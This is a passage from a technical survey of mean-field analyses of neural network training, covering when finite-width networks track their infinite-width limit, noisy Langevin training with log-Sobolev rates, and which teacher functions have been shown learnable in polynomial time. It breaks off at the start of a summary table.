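In experiments, the loss often decayed fast enough. Glasgow and Bruna trained both layers of a ReLU network with 32,768 neurons on targets that depend on one of 128 input coordinates. The integral of √Lₜ levelled off for all four degrees of smoothness they tried. When the targets depended on two coordinates, it levelled off for the smoother targets but not for the roughest. They also solved the mean-field equation on a grid for neurons on an ordinary sphere. The loss fell fast enough for smooth target distributions but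 too slowly for a singular one, which has no density, even though training was still converging to the target. A finite-width teacher has no density either, so the loss may also decay too slowly in the teacher–student problem.

The case of a one-neuron teacher, exponent 2 and fixed-length students is borderline. Most neurons leave the equator after a time of order log d. Let u be the share still near it, which roughly equals the root-mean-square error. The pull on these neurons is proportional to u, so their alignments grow at the relative rate 2u. The share u shrinks at the same relative rate, which gives du/dt = −2u². The error therefore falls like 1/(2t) and the loss like t^(−2), so the integral of √Lₜ diverges, but only as fast as log t. Glasgow and Bruna show that a version of their bound still holds at exactly this rate, with a smaller power of 1/m.

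### Long plateaus and slow tails

For exponents of 4 and above, combining the two results does not work, because the 2025 theorem does not cover the long initial search and the 2026 theorem does not cover the approach to zero loss.

During the initial plateau, the loss is not small, so the integral of √Lₜ grows in proportion to the plateau's length. In the fourth-degree example with d = 10,000, the root-mean-square error takes about 4,100 units of time to fall from 1 to 0.5. The integral over this period alone is at least 2,050, so even with C = 1 the growth factor is at least e^2050, or about 10⁸⁹⁰. The plateau's length is proportional to d, so this factor is exponential in d. The result is effectively the Grönwall bound again, because the bound on the local Hessian depends only on the size of the error. It doesn't account for the landscape also being nearly flat at the equator, which is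 the property that self-concordance exploits.

The loss also falls too slowly at the end of training for the integral of √Lₜ to level off. Solving Glasgow and colleagues' time bound for the loss gives a decay like t^(−2/(k*−1)), which is t^(−2/3) for k* = 4 and slower for larger k*. For k* = 4, the integral then grows like t^(2/3). A sharper analysis of the same network would probably not help, since the direct calculation for the fourth-degree example gave the same rate.

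The 2025 theorem can't cover the end of training by itself either, because of its factor exp(C/δ). So for a teacher with a long plateau, neither paper shows that the required width is polynomial in both d and 1/ε. Glasgow and Bruna list slower decay and delays that grow with dimension as open problems, and they do not settle whether their condition on the decay rate is necessary.

### When the infinite network learns too fast

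Wide networks followed the limit closely in the simulations, but they cannot always do so. They cannot in Glasgow and colleagues' example from an earlier section, where the teacher is a single neuron with exponent k above 2 and the infinite network learns early by amplifying a few lucky neurons.

The infinite network's training time comes from a trade-off between luck and rarity. Ignoring constants, a neuron with initial alignment α needs a time of 1/α^(k−2) to reach the teacher, so luckier neurons arrive sooner. But they are also rarer, since their share of the population is about exp(−dα²). Once aligned, they grow exponentially, and they need a further time of about dα² to make up for their rarity. The best compromise is the alignment at which these two times are equal, which is α = d^(−1/k). The total time is then of order

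d^((k−2)/k)

The power of d here is below 1 for every k, so the infinite network always finishes in less time than order d. A network of polynomial width contains no such lucky neurons, so it relies on typical ones, which take time of order d^((k−2)/2). For k = 6, the infinite network takes time of order d^(2/3), and the polynomial-width network takes time of order d². A finite network would need about exp(d^((k−2)/k)) neurons to learn as fast as the infinite one.

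The example shows that the infinite-width limit can give the wrong training time. For a long period, the infinite network has learned the target while the finite one has learned almost nothing, so the gap between them is as large as the target. The example does not show that learning is hard, since Glasgow and colleagues expect the finite network to learn the teacher in polynomial time. A gap this large can also appear when training adjusts the output weights and nothing limits their size.

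The theory's two aims therefore conflict. Chizat and Bach's proof of global convergence depends on rare neurons growing exponentially until they affect the network's output, but here that growth makes real networks diverge from the infinite one. Fixing the neurons' lengths and output weights, as the 2025 theorem does, removes this problem, but then the flow can get stuck at a positive loss, as it did with the odd activation z³ − 3z. The example also suggests that the exponential factor in Glasgow and Bruna's bound reflects more than a weakness of their proof, since a plateau of length T may require a width exponential in T if neurons can grow freely.

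Fixing the neurons' lengths does not rule out every failure. If training drew a constant fraction of the neurons exponentially close to a saddle, tiny sampling errors would determine when and in which direction each one left, and polynomially many neurons could not be expected to follow the limit. Glasgow and colleagues speculate that adding a very small amount of random noise to the neurons' motion might keep them from getting so close.

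## Does adding noise to training give a polynomial guarantee?

Adding Gaussian noise to the neurons' motion gives two guarantees that noiseless training lacks. The infinite network converges at an exponential rate, and a finite network stays close to it for all time. But the rate depends on the noise level, and for a teacher with a few neurons in high dimension d, the known bounds on training time are exponential in d.

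### What the noise changes

In mean-field Langevin dynamics, each neuron follows

dwᵢ = −[∇U(wᵢ; ρ) + 2λr wᵢ] dt + √(2λ) dBᵢ

Here Bᵢ is a Brownian motion (a continuous random walk), independent for each neuron, and the temperature λ sets the strength of the noise. The term 2λr wᵢ comes from a penalty λr‖w‖² on large weights, which keeps the noise from driving the weights to infinity. On a computer, this becomes gradient descent with a fresh Gaussian vector added to each neuron's weights at every step.

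The density of neurons in the infinite network then satisfies

∂ρₜ/∂t = ∇·(ρₜ ∇[U(w; ρₜ) + λr‖w‖² + λ log ρₜ(w)])

The noise acts like an extra landscape, λ log ρₜ, which is high where neurons are crowded and so spreads them out. The flow is still a Wasserstein gradient flow, but it now descends the free energy instead of the loss:

F(ρ) = L(ρ) + λr ∫‖w‖² ρ(w) dw + λ ∫ρ(w) log ρ(w) dw

The last integral is the negative entropy, which is large when the neurons are concentrated. Apart from a constant, the two added terms equal λ KL(ρ‖ν), where ν is a Gaussian with variance 1/(2r) in each coordinate. KL(ρ‖ν) = ∫ρ log(ρ/ν) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when ρ = ν and grows as ρ concentrates where ν has little mass.

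The free energy is strictly convex in ρ, so it has only one minimiser. Training stops when the expression in square brackets is constant wherever there are neurons. Without noise, the flow could stop at a bad distribution because the places where new neurons would help were empty. With noise, the density is positive everywhere, so the expression must be constant over the whole weight space, and that is the condition for a global minimum. The minimiser therefore satisfies

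ρ*(w) ∝ exp(−U(w; ρ*)/λ − r‖w‖²)

Because ρ* is a density, it never equals the atomic measure of a finite-width teacher. At low temperature, though, it can form narrow bumps around the teacher's neurons.

### How a log-Sobolev inequality gives a rate

Mei and colleagues had already proved in 2018 that noisy training converges, but without a rate. Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki (2022), in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat (2022), in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, proved that it is exponential under suitable conditions. Both proofs use the distribution in which the neurons would settle if U stopped changing:

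pₜ(w) ∝ exp(−U(w; ρₜ)/λ − r‖w‖²)

Apart from a constant, the expression in square brackets equals λ log(ρₜ/pₜ), so the free energy falls at the rate

dF/dt = −λ² ∫‖∇log(ρₜ/pₜ)‖² ρₜ dw

The proof must show that this rate is large whenever F is far above its minimum. A distribution p satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant α if, for every ρ,

KL(ρ‖p) ≤ (1/2α) ∫‖∇log(ρ/p)‖² ρ dw

The inequality means ρ cannot differ much from p while the ratio ρ/p is nearly flat. For a Gaussian with variance s², α is 1/s². If p has two well-separated bumps, α is tiny, because ρ can put the wrong share of its mass in each bump while ρ/p stays constant within each bump.

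Convexity supplies the remaining step. Replace the loss by its linear approximation at ρₜ, which never exceeds the true loss. The approximate free energy agrees with F at ρₜ, and pₜ minimises it, with a gap of exactly λ KL(ρₜ‖pₜ). Since the approximation lies below F everywhere,

F(ρₜ) − F(ρ*) ≤ λ KL(ρₜ‖pₜ)

Combining the three formulas shows that the gap F(ρₜ) − F(ρ*) shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2αλt) if every pₜ satisfies the inequality with the same α.

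These results assume that each neuron's contribution to the output is bounded and smooth in its weights, which usually means fixing the output weights. Zhang, Huang and Yu (2022), in *Mean-Field Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, removed this restriction with a penalty chosen to control large weights. They also note that an earlier exponential rate relied on strong regularisation, whereas their regularisation can be arbitrarily weak.

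### Why finite networks stay close

Without noise, small errors can compound, and the available bounds that hold for all time require the loss to fall quickly. With noise, convergence continually shrinks earlier errors. Roughly, if a network of width m adds error at a rate C/m and convergence removes it at the relative rate 2αλ, the total error levels off at C/(2αλm) instead of growing with time.

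Suzuki, Wu and Nitanda (2023), in *Convergence of mean-field Langevin dynamics*, proved a bound that also covers discrete steps. For a small step size η, the free energy per neuron after j steps exceeds the infinite network's minimum by at most about

exp(−αληj/2) · (initial gap) + C₁η/α + C₂/(αλm)

The step-size and width errors don't grow with j, but a small α makes both large. *Uniform-in-N log-Sobolev inequality* (Chewi, Nitanda and Zhang, 2024) proves a log-Sobolev inequality for the joint equilibrium distribution of all the neurons, with a constant that does not depend on the number of neurons. *Improved Particle Approximation Error for Mean Field Neural Networks* (Nitanda, 2024) removes α from the width term for the free energy, so a tiny α need not require an enormous width, though the training time still depends on α.

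### Why a small loss requires a low temperature

Since ρ* minimises the free energy, we can compare it with any other distribution μ:

L(ρ*) ≤ L(μ) + λ KL(μ‖ν)

To guarantee a small loss this way, we need a μ that fits the teacher and a temperature λ low enough to keep the penalty λ KL(μ‖ν) small. For a teacher with one neuron, we might choose a μ whose neurons all point within 10 degrees of the teacher's. In 100 dimensions, only about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁷ of all directions are that close, and KL(μ‖ν) is at least the logarithm of the inverse of this fraction, which is about 177. Keeping the penalty near 0.01 requires a temperature of about 0.00006. For a fixed angle, the divergence grows in proportion to the dimension d, so the temperature has to shrink like 1/d.

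The standard bound on α shrinks much faster. If |U| is at most B everywhere, then pₜ is a Gaussian multiplied by a factor that varies by at most exp(2B/λ), up to normalisation. A classical perturbation argument, due to Holley and Stroock, then gives

α ≥ r exp(−4B/λ)

For r = B = 1, the table gives the time within which this bound guarantees that the free-energy gap falls by a factor of e (about 2.7).

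| Temperature λ | Penalty for the 10-degree cone | Bound on α | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 177 | 0.018 | 27 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 10¹⁸ |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁷⁵ |
| 0.00006 | 0.01 | about 10^−29,000 | about 10^29,000 |

Starting at a high temperature and lowering it slowly doesn't avoid the problem. Chizat proved that the loss approaches its unregularised minimum if the temperature falls like c/log t. Reaching temperature λ then takes time exp(c/λ), which is about 3 × 10⁴³ for c = 1 and λ = 0.01.

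### When noise really does slow training

The fourth-degree teacher from the earlier sections shows that the exponential delay can be real. Since nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to its single neuron w*, random kicks tend to reduce a student neuron's alignment α = w·w* (not the log-Sobolev constant). At the start of training, the alignment drifts at the average rate

4α³(1 − α²) − λ(d − 1)α

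The first term comes from the teacher's pull and the second from the noise. When d = 10,000, a typical neuron starts at α = 0.01.

At temperatures above 1/d (0.0001 here), the noise is stronger than the pull at every alignment. The neurons quickly reach equilibrium, but they remain spread almost uniformly and have learned almost nothing.

At λ = 0.00001, the minimiser of the free energy has learned most of the teacher. By the comparison above, its loss is at most about 0.13, compared with 0.5 at the start. But the teacher's effect on a neuron exceeds that of the noise only once α passes about 0.16. Random fluctuations have to move the neuron that far against the drift, which takes more than 10²⁷ units of time, compared with 1,250 without noise. This time grows roughly as exp(λd²/16), so it is exponential in d when λd is fixed at a value below 1.

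At temperature λ = 10⁻⁸, the escape takes about as long as it does without noise. U varies by 1 over the sphere at the start, so the perturbation bound on the log-Sobolev constant contains a factor of about exp(−10⁸). The bound is far too pessimistic here, but training at this temperature is almost the same as noiseless training, so the noise gives no useful guarantee.

### Sparse parities

Suzuki, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Feature learning via mean-field Langevin dynamics*, worked out the resources noisy training needs for a complete learning problem. The inputs have d entries of ±1/√d, and the label is the sign of the product of k unknown entries. A small network can represent this label, and the proof constructs a good student from 2(k + 1) clusters of neurons. The student uses a bounded activation and trains on the logistic loss, a standard classification loss.

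A network trained on n examples misclassifies at most a fraction of order k²(log k)²d/n of inputs, ignoring logarithms of n. For fixed k, the number of examples needed therefore grows linearly with d, whereas any fixed-kernel method needs on the order of dᵏ. With on the order of d² examples, the network classifies every input correctly with high probability. The proof's bounds on width and training steps are exponential in d.

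Suzuki and colleagues removed the exponential dependence on the final accuracy by halving the temperature in rounds. With the logistic loss, |U| is at most proportional to the current loss, so the landscape becomes flatter as the loss falls. Each round ends with a loss of at most about Rλ, where R is the divergence KL(μ‖ν) of a good solution μ. The ratio B/λ in the perturbation bound therefore stays below a constant times kR, however low the temperature becomes. But R is proportional to d, so the exponential dependence on dimension remains.

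The saving in examples over kernel methods is large, but it is less impressive given the amount of computation. For fixed k, one could instead try every set of k entries, which takes on the order of dᵏ trials. With d = 100 and k = 3, there are only 161,700 sets.

In simulations with k = 2, a network of 2,000 neurons learned with far less computation than the theorem requires. Suzuki and colleagues varied d from 5 to 150, set the temperature to 0.1/d and trained for 10,000 steps. The number of examples needed to beat guessing grew roughly linearly with d, and accuracy was almost perfect with on the order of d² examples. But k = 2 is an easy case, since neurons trained without noise find the relevant directions in time logarithmic in d when the leap is 2. The experiment doesn't show how long noisy training takes for larger k.

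### Replacing d with an effective dimension

Mousavi-Hosseini, Wu and Erdogdu (2025), in *Learning Multi-Index Models with Neural Networks via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, extended the approach to nearly any target that depends on the input through k fixed directions, which includes finite-width teachers. Their costs depend on an effective dimension:

d_eff = (total variance of the inputs) / (average variance along the k directions)

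If the inputs vary equally in all directions, d_eff equals d. It is smaller when the inputs vary most along the directions the teacher depends on. For example, in 10,000 dimensions, d_eff is 100 if the variance along a single-neuron teacher's direction is 101 times the variance in every other direction.

The number of examples needed is proportional to d_eff, up to logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the information exponent, which determines how many examples one-pass training needs. But the bounds on the width and the number of steps are of order d · exp(d_eff), ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Even with d_eff = 100, the exponential is about 10⁴³. These bounds become quasi-polynomial, meaning they grow only slightly faster than a polynomial, when d_eff is at most a power of log d. Nitanda et al. (2023), in *How Structured Data Guides Feature Learning*, likewise showed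 for parities that both the sample size and the width can be smaller when the inputs vary most along the relevant entries.

For the usual test problem with standard Gaussian inputs, the result is therefore exponential in d. It also requires a loss with bounded slope, which excludes the squared loss. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues note that some exponential scaling may be unavoidable at this sample size, because their theorem allows extremely hard target functions. A teacher with a few ordinary neurons may be much easier to learn, but the proof doesn't use its simplicity.

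### Polynomial time on a sphere, and what it costs

Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also found a setting where the log-Sobolev constant is not exponentially small. They restrict the weights to a compact curved space such as the unit sphere. The curvature they use, Ricci curvature, tends to bring random walks from different starting points closer together, and on the sphere in d dimensions it equals d − 2. If it is at least ϱd for some constant ϱ, a theorem of Bakry and Émery gives

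α ≥ ϱd − CK/λ

where C bounds the slope of the loss and K measures how sharply the neurons' responses curve as their weights change. (Here α is the log-Sobolev constant again.) As long as λ stays above CK/(ϱd), the constant is positive and no exponential appears. The infinite network then comes within a constant times ε of the best achievable loss in a time at most logarithmic in 1/ε, ignoring the smoothness constants. The theorem doesn't cover finite width or discrete steps, though Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues expect their cost to be polynomial.

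The polynomial guarantee requires a temperature of at least order 1/d, which was too high to learn the one-neuron teacher in the fourth-degree example. Reaching a small loss ε at this temperature requires a good solution μ whose divergence from the uniform distribution on the sphere is at most of order εd. Neurons confined to a cone of angle θ have a divergence of about d log(1/sin θ). Ignoring constants, an accuracy of ε = 0.01 would therefore require the cone to reach about 82 degrees from its axis, where a neuron's alignment with the axis is only 0.14.

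A teacher whose neurons cover the sphere fairly evenly can meet this condition. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues point out that the condition requires the number of teacher neurons to grow with d, so it excludes teachers with a fixed number of neurons, the case that matters here. They leave open whether a weaker condition might cover those teachers.

### What the network has learned at equilibrium

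At lower temperatures, the equilibrium is a good solution. In *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, Shang, Wakayama and colleagues (2026) studied students on the sphere with Gaussian inputs and a teacher of M distinct neurons with positive masses. The teacher and student share a smooth, bounded activation whose first M Hermite coefficients are nonzero.

They proved that if λd is small and there are enough examples, the equilibrium distribution forms a spike around each teacher neuron, with approximately the right mass. The entropy term penalises such concentration, but at low temperature the loss outweighs it. With unlimited data, the share of neurons farther than a distance q from every teacher neuron is at most about

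√(λd(2 + log(1/(λd)))) / q²

up to a constant that depends on the teacher and the activation. Ignoring that constant, the bound puts 98% of the neurons within a distance of ½ when λd = 10⁻⁶. In 100 dimensions, this is a temperature of 10⁻⁸, at which the perturbation bound on the training time is astronomically large.

For a fixed dimension, the spikes disappear when the temperature is much larger than one. Shang and colleagues also proved that the equilibrium network's mean squared error falls as Md/n with n examples, up to logarithmic factors. But their results describe the limit of very long training, where the time needed can be exponential in n, and they say that finite training times are left to future work. This limitation matters in the fourth-degree example, where the equilibrium network has learned the teacher but a real network would take more than 10²⁷ units of time to reach equilibrium.

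### Avoiding the log-Sobolev inequality

Noise can also help without bringing the network to equilibrium. In *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics*, Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues (2026) analysed noisy training of finite-width networks with any fixed number of layers. They chose the weight penalty so that the initial Gaussian distribution of the weights would be the equilibrium if the loss were zero everywhere.

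A version of the second law of thermodynamics implies that the distribution of the weights never moves further from equilibrium during training. Tsipory and colleagues use this to bound how far the distribution can move from its starting point. In their setting, an event with probability p at the start has probability at most about p^(cλ) at any later time, for some constant c. An event that is unlikely enough at the start therefore stays unlikely throughout training, even if individual weights move a long way.

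This bound applies to the matrix of neural tangent kernel values between training inputs, whose smallest eigenvalue must stay well above zero for the training errors to shrink exponentially. In a wide network with random weights, a small eigenvalue is extremely unlikely, and the bound implies it stays unlikely during training. The training loss then falls exponentially to a floor set by the noise, at a rate that doesn't decrease as the temperature falls.

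Under the standard scaling of weights, reaching a training loss of ε on n examples requires a temperature of at most order ε/n for one hidden layer and ε/n² for deeper networks. The corresponding widths are of order n²/ε and n³/ε, up to logarithmic factors. These widths are polynomial in n and 1/ε, but 10,000 examples and ε = 0.1 require about a billion neurons with one hidden layer. For one hidden layer, switching off the noise after a while lets the training loss reach zero with high probability. In experiments, the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights changed substantially, which suggests that this training need not be lazy.

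The theorem bounds the training loss for any bounded labels, including random ones that no network could predict on new inputs, so it can't show that a student has learned its teacher. Tsipory and colleagues explain that this generality also requires a low temperature. At temperatures well above 1/n, a known bound keeps the test loss close to the training loss, so a small training loss on random labels would imply that the network could predict them. A result at higher temperatures would have to assume some structure in the labels, which a teacher would provide. But Tsipory and colleagues could not extend their method to the mean-field scaling.

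## Which teachers has the approach been shown to learn in polynomial time?

Proving a polynomial guarantee with mean-field analysis takes two steps. The first is to bound the time the infinite-width network needs to learn the teacher, and the second is to show that a polynomial-width network stays close to the infinite-width one for that long. Theorists have done both for only a few targets. The results below are in order of training time, because errors are harder to control when training is longer.

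### Constant time: staircases

The infinite network learns some targets in a time that doesn't grow with d. Abbe and colleagues worked out which ones when the inputs have entries of ±1 and the target depends on P unknown entries z₁, …, z_P. (A fixed-size ReLU network with biases can compute any such target, so these count as finite-width teachers.) Every such target is a weighted sum of products of entries. It has the merged-staircase property if its products can be ordered so that each contains at most one entry that no earlier product contains. In the terms used earlier, this means its leap is at most 1.

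The functions z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ and z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ have the property. The function z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ lacks it because its second term introduces z₂ and z₃ together.

The equation for a single neuron shows why this matters. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be its weights on the three entries and a its output weight. In high dimension, these weights start at about 1/√d, which is nearly zero. While the student's output is small, and ignoring the irrelevant entries, u₂ changes at the rate

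du₂/dt = a E[g(z) σ′(u·z) z₂]

If u₂ and u₃ are zero, σ′(u·z) depends only on z₁. The update to u₂ involves the target multiplied by z₂. For the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, this product is z₁z₂ + z₁z₃, which averages to zero over z₂ and z₃. So u₂ stays at zero, and by symmetry so does u₃. For the full staircase z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃, the term z₁z₂ contributes a·E[z₁σ′(u₁z₁)] to the update, which is generally nonzero once u₁ has moved. The weights then grow one after another, with u₁ proportional to t, u₂ to t² and u₃ to t⁴.

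In a finite dimension d, u₂ and u₃ start at about 1/√d rather than zero, and for the target z₁ + z₁z₂z₃ they can grow exponentially. But reaching a constant size takes time of order log d, so no constant time is enough for every d.

Abbe and colleagues proved that the merged-staircase property is necessary for learning in constant time with a number of examples proportional to d. It is also nearly sufficient, except for targets with certain symmetries. For example, z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₄ stays the same if one swaps z₁ with z₂ and z₃ with z₄. Each neuron then has equal weights on z₁ and z₂, so the student can't fit z₁z₃ without also producing z₂z₃, which is not in the target. Almost any change to the coefficients removes the symmetry.

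Constant training time makes the Grönwall bound harmless. For one-pass training with step size η and batches of b examples, the bound on the gap between the outputs of the finite network and its limit is

e^(KT⁷) · [√((P + log d)/d) + √(log m/m) + √((d + log m)/b) · √η]

The constant K doesn't depend on d. If T doesn't either, the factor in front is constant, and the width needed for a given accuracy doesn't grow with the dimension. To make the last term small, η must be proportional to b/d, so the total number of examples, bT/η, is proportional to d. The factor in front may still be enormous. With K = 1 and T = 2, it is e^128, or about 4 × 10⁵⁵. If T were log d, the factor would grow faster than any power of d.

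In a simulation with 100 neurons and 100 input dimensions, the limit predicted the whole course of training on a four-step staircase well.

The sufficiency proof analyzes a procedure that trains the first layer for a short time and then only the output weights. The second phase is a convex problem in which the loss shrinks exponentially. But the theorem gives no explicit dependence on the target error ε. Because the second phase lasts for a time proportional to log(1/ε), the bound above gives a width that grows faster than any power of 1/ε. A direct analysis of the convex phase might give a better bound.

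### Staircases without coordinates

With Gaussian inputs, no set of coordinate axes is special, so a definition based on products of entries is no longer natural. Chen and Ge (2024), in *Mean-Field Analysis for Learning Subspace-Sparse Polynomials with Gaussian Input*, studied polynomials that depend on the input only through its projection z onto an unknown p-dimensional subspace. They replaced the missing staircase with a "reflective property". A target h has this property for a set of directions S if neurons with no component in S receive no push towards S, whatever their other components are. For most activation functions, this amounts to

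E[h(z) z_S] = 0 for every fixed value of the rest of z

where z_S is the part of z in S and the average is over z_S. Over any fixed training time, a student then learns essentially nothing about how h varies with z_S.

This test rules out some very simple teachers, such as two neurons of equal mass and length, at any angle to each other, with the same polynomial activation. The reflection that swaps v₁ and v₂ leaves the teacher unchanged but reverses the direction v₁ − v₂. The teacher therefore has zero correlation with that direction at every value of the other coordinate, and constant-time training can't separate the two neurons. ReLU neurons have the same symmetry, which is why Li and colleagues' students paused on the midline.

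Unequal masses remove this obstacle. If v₁ and v₂ are perpendicular with masses 1 and 2, the neurons first move along p, the direction of v₁ + 2v₂. Let q be the direction perpendicular to p in the same plane. If the activation has a second-degree part, the teacher contains a multiple of pq, which pushes the neurons towards q. Learning is slower here with equal masses, although they simplify most proofs.

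Chen and Ge also proved that, under a condition slightly stronger than the absence of this property, the loss shrinks exponentially at a rate independent of d, which implies that a number of examples proportional to d is enough. But they used an unusual algorithm, which trains the first layer p separate times and averages the resulting weight vectors. It then replaces the activation with (1 + z)ⁿ, where n is the target's degree, and trains only the output weights. They conjecture that the averaging is unnecessary.

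### Logarithmic time: a quartic function of one direction

Mahankali and colleagues changed the algorithm much less. Their target, introduced earlier, is an unknown fourth-degree polynomial h(q·x) of one direction, where h is even and the inputs are uniform on a sphere. The student's neurons have length one, output weights of 1/m and a different fourth-degree activation. The target has no first-degree part, so it lacks the merged-staircase property, and training takes time of order log d.

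By symmetry, each neuron of the infinite network needs only one number, its alignment α with q. Let c₂ and c₄ be the activation's coefficients of degree two and four, and let γ₂ and γ₄ be the target's coefficients divided by these. The student then fits the target when, approximately, its neurons' average α² is γ₂ and their average α⁴ is γ₄. Writing D₂ and D₄ for the current averages minus these goals, each neuron follows

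dα/dt ≈ −(1 − α²)(2c₂²D₂α + 4c₄²D₄α³)

At the start both D₂ and D₄ are negative and α is tiny, so every alignment grows at nearly the same relative rate, 2c₂²|D₂|.

Over a time of order log d, the standard Grönwall bound is polynomial in d, but its exponent depends on a loose constant. Mahankali and colleagues replaced the constant with a rate that follows the actual dynamics. During the long first phase, the distance between a real neuron and its infinite-width counterpart grows at a relative rate of at most about 2c₂²|D₂|, the same rate as the alignment. Both therefore grow by a factor of about √d, ignoring logarithms. A bound with twice this rate would have allowed growth by a factor of d. The proof would then have required roughly d times as many examples, cancelling the advantage over kernel methods. The rest of training takes only a power of log log d, so even a crude bound there adds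 a factor smaller than any power of d.

Late in training, D₂ and D₄ can have opposite signs. The two terms in the velocity then cancel at some alignment, and a student whose neurons had all gathered there would be stuck. To exclude this, the proof tracks Φ = log(α/√(1 − α²)), which changes at the simple rate

dΦ/dt ≈ −(2c₂²D₂ + 4c₄²D₄α²)

When D₄ is negative, Φ increases faster for neurons with larger alignments, so any two neurons move apart in Φ and they can't all collect at one point. When D₄ is positive and D₂ is negative, the neurons move together. If they all gathered at one alignment, the average of α⁴ would equal the square of the average of α². The proof excludes this by assuming that γ₄ is at least 1.1γ₂².

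The final theorem requires about d^3.1 examples and d^4.05 neurons, up to logarithmic factors. In 100 dimensions, this is about 1.6 million examples and 130 million neurons.

Kernel methods whose kernel depends only on the inner product of two inputs, including the lazy regime, need more examples than the network when d is very large. With at most d⁴/(log d)⁶ examples, the mean squared error of such a method is, with probability at least ½, at least three quarters of the squared size of the target's fourth-degree part. Ignoring the logarithmic factors in the network's requirement, d⁴/(log d)⁶ exceeds d^3.1 only when d is above about 500 million.

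The accuracy guarantee is a more serious limitation. The proof guarantees only that the finite network's root-mean-square error falls to order 1/log log d. For d = 10,000, log log d is about 2.2, and for d = 10¹⁰⁰ it is still only 5.4. The infinite network can reach any target error, but nobody has extended the finite-width proof to arbitrary target errors, so the result is not polynomial in 1/ε.

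### Slightly longer: many perpendicular neurons

A result from September 2026 goes beyond a single direction. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, studied the teacher

g(x) = |v₁·x| + … + |v_r·x|

with perpendicular vⱼ of length one and Gaussian inputs. Each absolute value is a pair of ReLU neurons, so this is a ReLU teacher with 2r neurons. The theorem also covers smooth even activations. The student starts from ordinary random weights of length about one, and each neuron contributes ‖w‖²σ(w·x/‖w‖)/m, so it can grow.

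The student learns the teacher in stages. It first matches the teacher's average output, in time about 1/r. The second-degree part of the teacher then moves the neurons into the r-dimensional subspace the teacher uses, in time of order log d. This part doesn't distinguish one direction in the subspace from another, so the student has to learn the individual vⱼ from the terms of degree four and above.

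This search took a time proportional to d in the earlier fourth-degree example, but here it takes place in only r dimensions. A typical neuron in the subspace has a squared alignment of about 1/r with a given vⱼ, while the best-aligned of m neurons has about (2 log m)/r. The squared alignment p grows at a rate proportional to p², so the best neurons align with vⱼ after a time of order r/log m. They then gain mass while the others lose it, because the total mass is already close to the amount needed to match the teacher.

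This reliance on the best neurons creates the problem described earlier, since an infinite network contains neurons that start out better aligned with the teacher's directions than any in a finite one. Zhou and colleagues therefore compare the student with a larger finite network instead of the infinite one. They use coordinates whose first r axes are the vⱼ, and the larger network contains every copy of each student neuron that can be made by flipping the signs of its coordinates and permuting those after the first r. Each copy is exactly as well aligned with the teacher's directions, up to sign, as the original, so the larger network has no better-aligned neurons than the student, but it has the symmetries that make the infinite network easy to analyse.

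For the absolute-value teacher, the theorem shows that gradient flow reaches any target error ε in a time of order r/ε. The network's width must be between d³ and some larger power of d, and training needs about d^(3+c) + dr⁴ log d/ε² examples for a small constant c. These bounds are polynomial in d and 1/ε, but the theorem doesn't bound the number of discrete steps. The flow includes weight decay until the last stage, and Zhou and colleagues change the neurons' step sizes during one short interval for technical reasons.

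The range of r is a bigger restriction. The theorem requires

log²d < r/log²r and r log²r < log³d

so the number of teacher neurons has to grow with d, and teachers with two or ten neurons are excluded. The theorem's probability of success, 1 − 1/r, would also say little for such a small r. Taken literally, with natural logarithms, the two conditions can't both hold until d exceeds roughly 10^700,000. They are probably much stricter than necessary. With d = 100, r = 20, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples, unmodified gradient descent went through the same stages in a simulation.

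### Polynomial time

*Depth Separation with Multilayer Mean-Field Networks* (Ren, Zhou and Ge, 2023) shows that a three-layer network can learn σ(1 − ‖x‖), a function that is one at the origin and falls to zero at distance one. This target needs longer training but has no hidden directions. Safran and co-authors had proved in 2019 that, for a particular heavy-tailed input distribution, no two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate it well.

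The student's first layer averages ‖w‖σ(w·x) over its neurons to produce a single "bottleneck" number, F(x), from which a second small network computes the output. If the first-layer neurons start evenly spread over a sphere, F(x) remains a multiple of ‖x‖ throughout training. The second network's neurons stay close together, so three numbers describe the whole infinite network: the factor multiplying ‖x‖, and the average weight and bias in the second network.

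The first-layer width and the time needed to reach loss ε are both polynomial in d and 1/ε, and the second part needs only a constant number of neurons. For most of the early training, finite-width errors grow at a relative rate of order d^(−2.5) over a time of order d^1.5. In 100 dimensions, ignoring constants, the errors grow at a relative rate of 0.00001 for 1,000 units of time, or by about 1% in total.

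The later stage is too long for such a bound, so the proof splits the loss into two parts:

L ≈ ½ E[(g(x) − f̃(x))²] + ½ w̄² E[(F̃(x) − F(x))²]

Here F̃ is F averaged over all inputs of the same length, f̃ is the network's output with F̃ in place of F, and w̄ is the average weight in the second part. The cross term nearly vanishes because g − f̃ depends only on ‖x‖. The second term is the finite-width error, so training reduces it along with the rest of the loss.

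The proof uses the population loss, so it doesn't bound the number of examples. Large gradients are clipped during training because the inputs are heavy-tailed. The first-layer neurons hardly change direction, since every direction is equally good. Ren and colleagues leave open what happens if the target depends on the length of an unknown projection of x, which would require the neurons to find a subspace.

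The 2025 theorem by Glasgow and colleagues covers a polynomial-time search for a hidden direction, but only for teachers with one neuron.

### The results side by side

In the table, "flow" means gradient flow. The table omits the noisy-training result on sparse parities because its bounds on width and time are exponential in d.

| Result | Target | Training | Width | Examples | Time | Main restrictions |
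|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abbe and colleagues | Merged staircase in P entries of ±1 | One-pass, first layer then second | Independent of d | Order d | Constant | Generic coefficients; no explicit dependence on ε |
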